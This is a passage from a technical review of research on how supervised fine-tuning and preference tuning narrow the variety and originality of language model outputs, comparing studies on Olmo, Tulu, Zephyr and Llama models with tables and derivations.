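| Suggestions accepted | | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions (0 to 1) | | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of key points between essays (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
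| Share of key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as one, but the groups ranked in the same order at the other cut-offs. Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than those in either of the other groups, while the base model had no significant effect on similarity. The parts that people wrote themselves were about as varied whichever model they used, so the increase in similarity came mainly from the tuned model's text.

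The differences between essays are small, and tuning may not fully explain them, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from a later base model than davinci. Padmakumar and He measured how alike the essays were and didn't ask anyone to judge their originality.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, controlled the training better but didn't test a base model. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's in wording and in semantic distance, but not in NLI diversity, which measures how much answers contradict each other.

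They also compared summaries of different posts. The gap was much smaller but didn't disappear, which suggests that RLHF had made the model write in a similar style whatever the post. To see whether the reward model alone was responsible, they sampled 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's ordinary summaries on the same two metrics, so the reward model's scoring can't fully explain the similar style.

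Summaries are a poor test of originality, because good summaries of the same post ought to resemble each other. Variety might matter more in responses to general instructions, but initial experiments on these found no meaningful difference between the models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their metrics, which suit short texts, didn't work on the longer answers. The SFT data may also have mattered, because the SFT model learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which had itself been tuned on feedback.

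*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared base and tuned models directly. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B each invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender | about 80% male | nearly all female |
| Personality types (of 16) | 16 | 6 |
| Average review length (characters) | 109 | 457 |
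| Clusters of similar review sentences | 14 | 6 |

The chat model's reviews were four times as long as the base model's but fell into fewer than half as many clusters, and nearly all were very positive. Some of the base model's variety was not useful, such as a coffee machine review from a child under ten, who is unlikely to write one.

The models also completed the phrase "Grace Hopper was" 200 times each, without a chat template. The average similarity between completions, based on shared words, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model, whose completions formed four groups. Both models received the same text, so prompt format can't explain the gap. But there are a limited number of accurate ways to begin a biography of a computer scientist, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in imagination.

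Mohammadi defines creativity as variety in wording and meaning, so the loss of creativity that the paper's title refers to is a loss of variety. The paper attributes this loss to RLHF, but Meta had also trained the chat model with SFT, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### Differences between people and random noise

A model can give varied answers without resembling a varied group of people. In the study by Murthy and colleagues, each simulated person twice named the colour most associated with a word. One person's two answers will differ as much as answers from two people if everyone has the same loose associations, but less if people see the word differently. To score a word, Murthy and colleagues subtract the average difference between one person's two answers from the average difference between different people's answers, then divide by √2. For example, if those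 averages are 10 and 32 units, the score is 22/√2, or about 15.6. A model that names colours at random gives highly varied answers but scores close to zero.

People scored an average of 15.82 over 199 words, and no model came close, even at high temperatures or with a prompt that assigned it an age, home town and job. Preference-tuned models generally scored the same as or lower than models tuned only to follow instructions, except for the Gemma pair when the temperature varied. In a regression, the estimated average effect of preference tuning was −0.495. If that is in the same units as the human score, it is much smaller than the gap between people and any model.

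A second test asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. It used the answers to estimate the probability that the group held more than one concept of a finch. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower and showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Preference tuning again lowered the score, by 0.079.

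These results compare one kind of tuned model with another and include no base model, although they are often cited as evidence of what tuning does to a base model. Some of the paired models share only a base model, so they may also differ in their supervised fine-tuning data. The tests measure how much simulated people disagree rather than how original their answers are, and a group can disagree even when every member gives a familiar answer.

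### Random numbers and games

West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. One task was generating random numbers, for which they collected 1,500 valid answers from each model in separate runs. The base model's answers were fairly even, while the tuned models gave 7 far too often. On a standard measure of distance from an even distribution, most of the tuned models scored at least about ten times as high as the base model.

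When asked for a random number, the tuned model chose 7 most often, as people do. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing bias.

When the models wrote ten numbers in one run, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost its lead, and three of the four tuned models used the numbers more evenly than it did. They did this partly by avoiding repeats, which isn't random either, because only about one in 650 truly random sequences of ten would contain no repeats. As with the DAT, measuring within a single run missed the tuned models' narrowness across runs.

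The researchers then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. In a version of hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| 70-billion-parameter model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
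|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games, and the same was true among the 8-billion-parameter models. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

This is good evidence that tuning concentrated the models' choices, but weak evidence about originality. A player could play rock paper scissors perfectly by rolling a die, because the rules list every move, no move is more inventive than another, and playing well only requires an even spread. An original writer has to find an answer that works and that few others would think of. The model from the brick example that nearly always proposes grinding the brick into pigment would be easy to beat in a game, but its answer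 would still be unusual compared with people's.

Of the studies in this section so far, only West and Potts's measured originality directly, in the poetry contests that the base model won. Among the others, Peeperkorn and colleagues came closest, by comparing models' stories with stories people had written for the same ideas. After tuning, more of a model's stories resembled some human story, but its stories as a whole covered less of the range of human stories. As with coverage on the AUT, this comparison can't show whether the stories unlike any human one were original or incoherent.

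### What comparisons from 2026 add

Newer work uses human text as the standard for how varied a model's outputs should be. Kang and colleagues gave their seven pairs real conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI models, and had each model write a person's next message eight times. The tuned models assigned very high probability to their own messages and much lower probability to the real human ones. The base models assigned about equal probability to both, as a model should if it has learned how people write. The base models' messages also kept more of the variety of human conversation in vocabulary, meaning and purpose.

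The task favours base models because writing like an ordinary person is close to what they learn in pretraining, whereas developers tune chat models to speak as assistants. The tuned models also received an instruction to simulate a user, while the base models continued the conversation without one.

The same study offers a new way to deal with a base model's irrelevant answers, in which the base model writes several candidates and a tuned model picks one without changing it. These "tandem" models had the best overall accuracy and diversity. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) had earlier combined base and tuned models by switching between them token by token. In a study of originality, the tuned model could also reject the strangest good answers, so people would need to check the answers it rejected.

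Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, asked whether favouring the answers people like is enough to move a model away from the answers people give. They started from tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, so this isn't a comparison with base models, but every training answer came from a person. For a question with several human answers, the share of training weight on answer i was

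qᵢ = exp(λsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λsⱼ),

where sᵢ is how well readers liked the answer and λ is the strength of the preference. Suppose a question has two answers, with scores of 1 and −1. When λ is 0, each gets half the weight. When λ is 0.5, the popular answer gets 73%, and when λ is −0.5, it gets 27%.

The trained models assigned lower probability to human answers they hadn't seen the further λ was from 0 in either direction. Randomly shuffling the weights among the answers lowered that probability at least as much. In this experiment, then, the models drifted from human writing because some answers were weighted more heavily than others, regardless of whether people liked those answers.

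Yuan and colleagues measured how closely a model matches people, which is different from how original it is. A model can move away from the human distribution by repeating a few popular answers or by giving answers that few people would think of, and either change makes typical human answers less probable.

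## Does preference tuning cause the narrowing, or does it begin earlier?

Researchers who tested models between the stages of tuning found that preference tuning usually reduces variety, but that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has often already reduced it, sometimes by much more. Others argue that both stages mainly bring out patterns the model learned in pretraining.

### What preference tuning optimises

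The objective of RLHF shows how it could narrow a model's answers. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before preference tuning, p(y) the probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Developers look for the p that maximises

(average reward under p) − β × KL(p, p₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement.

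Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-reward answer every time, because any probability on other answers lowers the average reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats this as a flaw in the objective, separate from mistakes in the reward or failures of the training algorithm.

With the penalty, the best p is

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × KL(p, q). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals q. DPO aims for the same optimum.

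If two answers get the same reward, moving to this optimum leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But a small difference in reward can have a large effect. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one gets a reward 0.3 higher than the other. With β at 1, the better-rewarded answer ends up with 57% of their combined probability. With β at 0.1, the value that *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives for an open model called Zephyr, it ends up with 95%. A reward that ranks one good answer slightly above the others can therefore narrow a model's answers, even if it has no bias towards familiar ones.

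### The typicality argument

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more specific cause. (They are not the team that built NoveltyBench.) Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. The researchers argue that raters therefore give higher marks to typical text even when it is no better, and they write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y) + ε.

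Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The probability that a base model assigns to an answer measures how typical it is.

Substituting this reward into the optimum gives a factor of exp(α ln p₀(y) / β), which equals p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

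ε multiplies every probability by the same factor, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Among equally useful answers, each answer's probability is therefore proportional to p₀(y)^γ, where γ is greater than 1 whenever raters have the bias. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

Suppose a model produces one of two equally good metaphors, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power gives 0.078 and 0.010, which rescale to about 88% and 12%, so the less common metaphor loses most of its share even though it is just as good.

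The algebra is correct, but it uses one model in two roles. The bias is towards text that is probable under the base model, whereas the penalty usually compares the tuned model with the SFT model from which preference tuning started. If the most probable answer differs between those models, the two effects don't combine into a single power. Suppose the base model gave the first metaphor 40% of the time and SFT raised this to 90%. With α/β still at 4, the bias towards the other metaphor, which is more probable under the base model, would reduce the first metaphor's share to 64%. In principle, a bias towards typical text could restore some of the variety that SFT removed.

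### Do raters favour typical text?

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A difference of two standard deviations in relative typicality raised an answer's chance of the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

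In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't match these pairs for correctness, and better answers may be more probable. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, so that one doesn't measure human taste.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, relevance or length, and the analysis of the matched pairs doesn't adjust for these differences. Some of the apparent preference for typical text could therefore be a preference for clear writing. In West and Potts's poetry contests, where correctness isn't a factor, originality had almost no correlation with readers' preferences.

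The estimate of α also doesn't match the formula, which multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole answer. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the matching α for the whole answer is a hundredth of their estimate, or 0.0057 instead of 0.57.

| Value of α (with β = 0.1) | γ | 60/40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57, used directly | 6.7 | 94/6 |
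| 0.0057, adjusted for 100 tokens | 1.057 | 61/39 |

The bias could still matter for long answers, because their probabilities often differ by far more than 60 to 40. If one 100-token answer has an average log-probability per token 0.3 higher than another's, its extra reward is 0.57 × 0.3, or 0.17. With β at 0.1, that multiplies its odds against the other answer by about 5.5. The HelpSteer data therefore support a bias towards typical text, but the estimate doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to explain the loss of variety.

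In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested the related idea that training might make models prefer predictable writing. They had models from two open families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, choose the better of two stories at each stage of training. Their best estimates showed that neither SFT nor DPO increased any model's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. But they used only ten writing prompts, so they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The result counts only slightly against the typicality argument, because how a model judges someone else's story may not reflect the rewards that shaped its own writing.

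### Variety after each stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after each training stage in three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows the change in average semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
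| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both of the main versions, SFT removed more variety than DPO did. Almost all of Think's loss occurred before preference tuning began. Instruct lost a further 23 points at DPO, more than a third of the variety remaining after SFT.

The small loss in RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model much, even without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, training to the optimum would remove every answer except those with the highest reward. In practice, training stops well before that, and a program that checks answers gives the same reward to every correct one. The amount of variety lost also depended on the type of check. Karouzos and colleagues found that the version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while versions rewarded for working code kept 88%.

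However, RL-Zero's rewards came from programs, so its results don't show what reinforcement learning from people's preferences would do. It also improved less than the other versions. Its creative writing was about as varied as the base model's, but a model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for Think and Instruct.

Studies of other models disagree about which stage matters most, partly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues had each stage of Tulu 3 70B continue poems and measured semantic distance. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from each stage of Zephyr and grouped the answers by the words they shared. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable each stage's stories were to a base model from the other family. Their score is the average negative log-probability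 per token, which is lower for more predictable text.

| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, semantic distance between poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Zephyr, groups among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Zephyr, surprise per token in stories | 2.11 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| OLMo 2 7B, surprise per token in stories | 1.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 |

The Tulu result weakens the claim that preference data is the fundamental cause, because about 70% of the total drop came before DPO. But DPO then halved what remained, so it also contributed substantially.

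*The Alignment Tax* calls DPO the main driver of uniformity in Zephyr, but SFT and DPO reduced the number of groups of answers by almost the same amount. That claim rests on the number of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group, which rose from 3 of 200 after SFT to 8 after DPO. In the same Zephyr models, stories became much more predictable after SFT and no more predictable after DPO. But predictability doesn't measure variety, since a set of conventional stories can still have different plots.

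Peeperkorn and colleagues found the opposite order in OLMo and OLMo 2. DPO reduced the models' coverage of the range of human stories much more than SFT did, and RLVR had little effect. Results from OLMo 2 can therefore support either answer, depending on whether researchers measure coverage of human stories or the predictability of the text. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reached a similar conclusion from controlled training runs, in which SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on the spread of next-token probabilities and on the variety of complete outputs.

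### Stage or training data?

Olmo 3's stages also differ in their data, so we can't attribute the losses to the training methods alone. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated Think's SFT data, about 2.3 million reasoning examples. Instruct's SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's larger loss at SFT to its imitating just two models.

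But Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points, rather than from the base model. This second round of SFT, on a different dataset, raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The −38 in the table is the net result of both rounds.

The DPO results have a similar problem. Think started DPO with much less variety than Instruct, so it may have had less to lose. Instruct's DPO data also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models, which Think's did not. Even as a share of the variety each model had before DPO, the drop was about 11% for Think and 37% for Instruct. The experiment can't show how much of that gap comes from the starting point and how much from the data.

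The order of the stages also affects how much of the loss each one appears to cause. Suppose SFT or DPO alone would reduce a model to 35% of its original variety, and neither could reduce it further. Whichever came first would appear to cause the whole loss. Think and Instruct ended up at similar levels by different routes, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give stronger evidence that SFT doesn't inherently narrow outputs. They compared models and people on the probability that two separate answers to the same question match. Before this SFT, three of four small tuned models gave matching survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did (median for each model). After enough SFT on people's answers, all four models' ratios were close to 1. On programming problems, some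 models began with more variety than the human solutions and others with less, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

They also proved a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If C is the probability that two answers match, then

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people, model).

If two people have a 20% chance of giving the same answer, and the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's is 0.01, then two answers from the model must have between a 10% and 30% chance of matching. This bound is loose, but the difference it allows between the model and people shrinks to zero as the model's distribution approaches the human one.

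Ordinary SFT data is less favourable to variety than the survey data in this experiment, because it often contains one answer per instruction, while a survey records many people's answers to the same question. It may also come from only a few models. Schaffelder and Gatt, in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on text from a wider range of models preserved more variety in the output.

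Preference tuning can also narrow a model's outputs indirectly, when the model learns from another model's answers during SFT. If developers tuned the teacher on people's preferences, its answers may already be narrow, and a student that imitates them can become narrow without any preference tuning of its own. A loss of originality during SFT therefore came before the student's own preference tuning, but the teacher's preference tuning may still have caused it.

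SFT can also narrow models on tasks that don't depend on taste. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* studied models fine-tuned to solve reasoning problems. During SFT, they became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, because they converged on a single line of reasoning. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this narrowing.

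### Does tuning reveal habits from pretraining?

Fortier and colleagues argue that the narrowing begins before SFT. They gave models the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and measured the average cosine similarity between 50 answers to each request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
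| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that the models' answers had already converged after SFT and that later stages added only modestly. This fits Olmo 3 better than Tulu. Measured by semantic distance, DPO removed about 14% of the remaining variety in the Olmo models but about a third in both Tulu models. The smaller Tulu model's similarity after SFT was also close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that the reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind* found for pairs of answers with different ideas, so it isn't clear evidence of convergence.

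The requests that produced the most similar answers after SFT also tended to do so after later stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. DPO and RLVR therefore seem to have strengthened an existing pattern more than they created a new one. But some requests have fewer good answers than others, which would also produce this correlation between stages.

#### Planting metaphors in the training data

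To test whether SFT creates the pattern, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 that taught it a format for metaphors. None of the examples covered the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The trained model still favoured one comparison for most topics, such as time as a river. SFT can't have taught it these comparisons directly, so they probably came from pretraining.

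The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and sampled 100 answers for each topic. When they added the metaphor the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, compared with only 1% to 12% when they added its sixth most common one. The model didn't pick up implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

From this they conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up limits that conclusion, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated the example five to seven times. A dataset with millions of examples could easily contain a phrase or plot that often.

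Another of their results suggests that SFT data can also weaken a favourite. When they updated all the model's weights, the favourite comparisons made up an average of 43% of answers. Adding the five food metaphors to the SFT data reduced this to 26%, even though the model never used those metaphors. For nostalgia, the share of answers comparing it to a photograph fell from 79% to 32%. The average drop was smaller, from 39% to 32%, when they trained only a small set of added weights, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

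#### Prompting a base model to converge

The researchers also tried to produce the same narrowing in base models without any tuning. When they used a plain text opening to ask for a metaphor, the answers varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of answers, and Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%. The plain opening also produced sentences that were hard to sort by program, so some of the apparent variety may come from matching ideas that the program failed to group together.

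Showing a base model three example metaphors had a similar effect, but the choice of examples mattered a lot. The table shows the results for time.

| Examples in the prompt | River | Thief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three common metaphors | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| One common, one less common, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Three less common metaphors | 27% | 2% | 71% |

These results show that a base model can converge on a few familiar answers but does not always do so. It has learned to continue many kinds of document, some more predictable than others. If the same plain request gets varied answers before tuning and uniform answers afterwards, tuning has caused the change in what users see, even if the tuned model's most common answers came from pretraining.

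SFT also changed the model's favourite comparisons for three of the five topics, which is evidence that tuning does more than reveal the base model's habits. With the chatbot-style opening, the base Llama model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to light. After SFT, it most often compared them to a photograph, a map and a compass, respectively. Its favourites for time and doubt stayed the same. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations and that training data can affect which one comes out.

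Base training can include instructions, as Olmo 3's did, so a base model may also have learned how chatbots write. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged more readily for this reason. Some of what looks like a habit from pretraining could come from the outputs of models that other developers had already tuned. The researchers didn't search the pretraining text, so they can't tell whether such a habit came from those outputs or from human writing.

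Prompting can also increase variety. Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu 3 70B for five poems at a time with a probability for each, and variety after DPO was about 30%, compared with 10.8% when they asked for one poem. Part of the gain may come from writing several poems in one run, where the model can avoid repeating itself. But asking for a list without probabilities helped less, which suggests that much of the base model's range survives tuning. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was removing the Think models' reasoning, which left variety almost the same.

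### The 2022 dispute over "mode collapse"

Researchers were arguing about the cause before open models made it easy to test each training stage. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few outputs, in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The post's title originally gave RLHF as the cause, but the post now opens with a correction because OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

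*Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number, but OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated examples, not with RLHF. A reply on LessWrong, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that it didn't strongly favour 97. Across several prompts, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently the most spread out.

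Commenters objected that this measure could miss the repetition users had noticed. A model can have many choices for the next word and still end every story with a wedding party. One commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than text-davinci-002, regardless of the token probabilities.

The correction ruled out the RLHF algorithm as the cause in that one case, but not human preferences. OpenAI had used human ratings to choose its fine-tuning examples, so the raters' taste could have narrowed the model through SFT. RLHF was still associated with mode collapse afterward. A 2023 survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, listed mode collapse among the problems to which reinforcement learning contributes, while noting that such collapse can be helpful or harmful.

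### How to isolate preference tuning

Testing a model immediately before and after DPO shows the effect of that round of training. In these tests, DPO reduced variety in Tulu 3 and in the Instruct version of Olmo 3. Kirk and colleagues found the same for RLHF in a summarisation experiment. But these comparisons can't show whether the preference judgments caused the reduction, because the model also received extra training on a particular set of answers.

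A cleaner experiment would start from one SFT checkpoint, trained on several human-written answers to each instruction so that it didn't inherit another model's habits. Researchers would then train four copies on the same prompts for the same number of steps:

- DPO on people's real judgments
- DPO on the same pairs, with the preferred answer chosen at random
- SFT on only the answers that people preferred
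- DPO on real judgments between answers that the base model finds equally probable

If random judgments narrowed the model as much as real ones, people's preferences wouldn't be the cause. If SFT on the preferred answers had the same effect as DPO, selecting those answers would be enough to cause the narrowing. If the typicality argument is right, the copy trained on equally probable answers should narrow less, because raters couldn't favour the more typical answer. Changing β would test this less well, because a higher β should reduce the effect of any difference in reward, whether or not it came from typicality.

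Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment from a narrower SFT checkpoint and directly from the base model to find out how much the result depends on the training before preference tuning.

People would also have to rate single answers from each copy for originality and appropriateness, because nearly all the stage-by-stage evidence so far measures only variety or predictability.

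## Is the loss originality, or only bad answers?

Some of the variety that tuning removes comes from bad answers. Suppose a base model responds to four requests for a story with one good story, a list of writing prompts, some forum comments and a sentence that repeats until the program stops it. Those outputs will score higher on a distance-based measure of variety than four decent stories from a tuned model. A drop in the score after tuning could therefore mean only that the model gives fewer bad answers.

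Lake and colleagues concluded that tuning lost little useful information on questions with several reasonable answers. They compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version, sampling five base answers for each chat answer. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer also covered. The base answers with the most content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful.

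They also put three example answers in the base model's prompt, without any training. On both sets of questions, this closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness between the base and chat models. It produced 57% of the chat model's extra similarity on one set but only 32% on the other, so a model may be able to become much more helpful without becoming as uniform as the chat model. (The chat model also wrote longer answers, which tend to share more words.)

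However, helpfulness ratings can miss originality, since a strange but clever suggestion might get a low rating. The experiment also didn't include creative writing.

### Variety among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues tested the objection on tasks where a program can check the answers. For each prompt, they calculated the average semantic distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If tuning only removed errors, the correct answers should be as varied after tuning as before.

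The table compares the Olmo 3 base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Test | All answers: base | All answers: Instruct | Correct answers: base | Correct answers: Instruct | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
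| MBPP (code) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives lower figures for two of these tests, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. Neither matches the figures calculated from the averages in its results table, which are 91% for IFEval and 62% for MBPP for Instruct, and 95% and 65% for Think. The 38% may be the share of the MBPP drop that came from removing errors, since 100% minus 62% is 38%. On either set of figures, removing errors explains part of the loss, but how much depends heavily on the task.

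The HumanEval comparison, which looks like the best case for the objection, is fragile. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems (about 23) in at least one of its 16 attempts, while Instruct solved 98%. The base model's correct answers therefore come from a small set of problems, probably easy ones with an obvious solution, which would make them look less varied than they would be on the full set.

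The IFEval figure has the opposite weakness. The program checks only whether an answer follows rules about its form, such as a word limit, and a base model can stay within a word limit while writing nonsense. Some of the 91% could therefore still be unwanted variety.

Variety can also have practical value on these tasks. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off, which both solved about 49% of algebra problems on one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think. But this voting also works better when wrong answers differ from each other, so varied errors may explain part of the larger gain.

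### Better stories, but fewer kinds

No program can mark a story as correct, so for creative writing Karouzos and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to choose between stories by the base and tuned models.

| Olmo 3 model | Effective number of different stories (of 16) | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
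| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |

The tuned model's 97.3% win rate is good evidence that the base model usually failed to write a readable story, but much weaker evidence that the stories lost in tuning were all bad. If a few of the base model's stories are as good as the tuned model's and win half of their comparisons, while the rest always lose, then about one base story in 19 is as good. A sample of 100 base stories would include about five good ones, and those five could differ from each other more than 100 of the tuned model's stories do.

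The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is itself a tuned model, so it may favor the qualities that preference tuning rewards. It also judged which story was better, not which was more original. When West and Potts asked people to judge originality and pleasantness separately, the base model's poems won on originality but lost on pleasantness. Karouzos and colleagues treat the machine judgments of creative writing as supplementary context, not primary evidence.

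### Counting only the good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) built quality into the diversity metric and got the opposite of the usual result. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task describes an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asks for a function that processes it in any way the model chooses. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

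A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result for every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return identical results on all the tests, even if their code differs. The researchers score each pair of programs 0 if both are invalid or if both are valid and the same, and 1 otherwise. The model's score is the average over all pairs.

If a share v of the programs is valid, and a share δ of the pairs of valid programs differ, the score is approximately

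v²δ + 2v(1 − v).

The second term is included because a pair with one valid and one invalid program counts as different. Three invented models illustrate this.

| Model | Valid programs | Valid pairs that differ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 100% | 0.36 |
| Tuned | 80% | 50% | 0.64 |
| One program, often broken | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |

The tuned model scores higher than the base model because it writes four times as many valid programs, even though they repeat each other far more. That result is sensible for a user who wants many working programs from a fixed number of attempts. The result in the last row is harder to defend, because that model produces only one working idea and still scores higher than the base model when its failures are counted as different from its successes.

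In the real data, preference-tuned models scored 1.29 standard deviations higher than base models and 0.77 higher than SFT models. The gain over SFT came mostly from models trained with reinforcement learning. For DPO models, it was 0.39 and not statistically significant. The preference-tuned group also includes Tulu 3 models trained with RLVR, so the result doesn't come only from training on people's preferences.

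When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, those from the preference-tuned models were 1.31 standard deviations less varied than those from the SFT models. This agrees with most of the results for Olmo 3. Preference tuning gives users more good programs, but more of those programs do the same thing.

For stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

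q₁ × q₂ × (1 − similarity),

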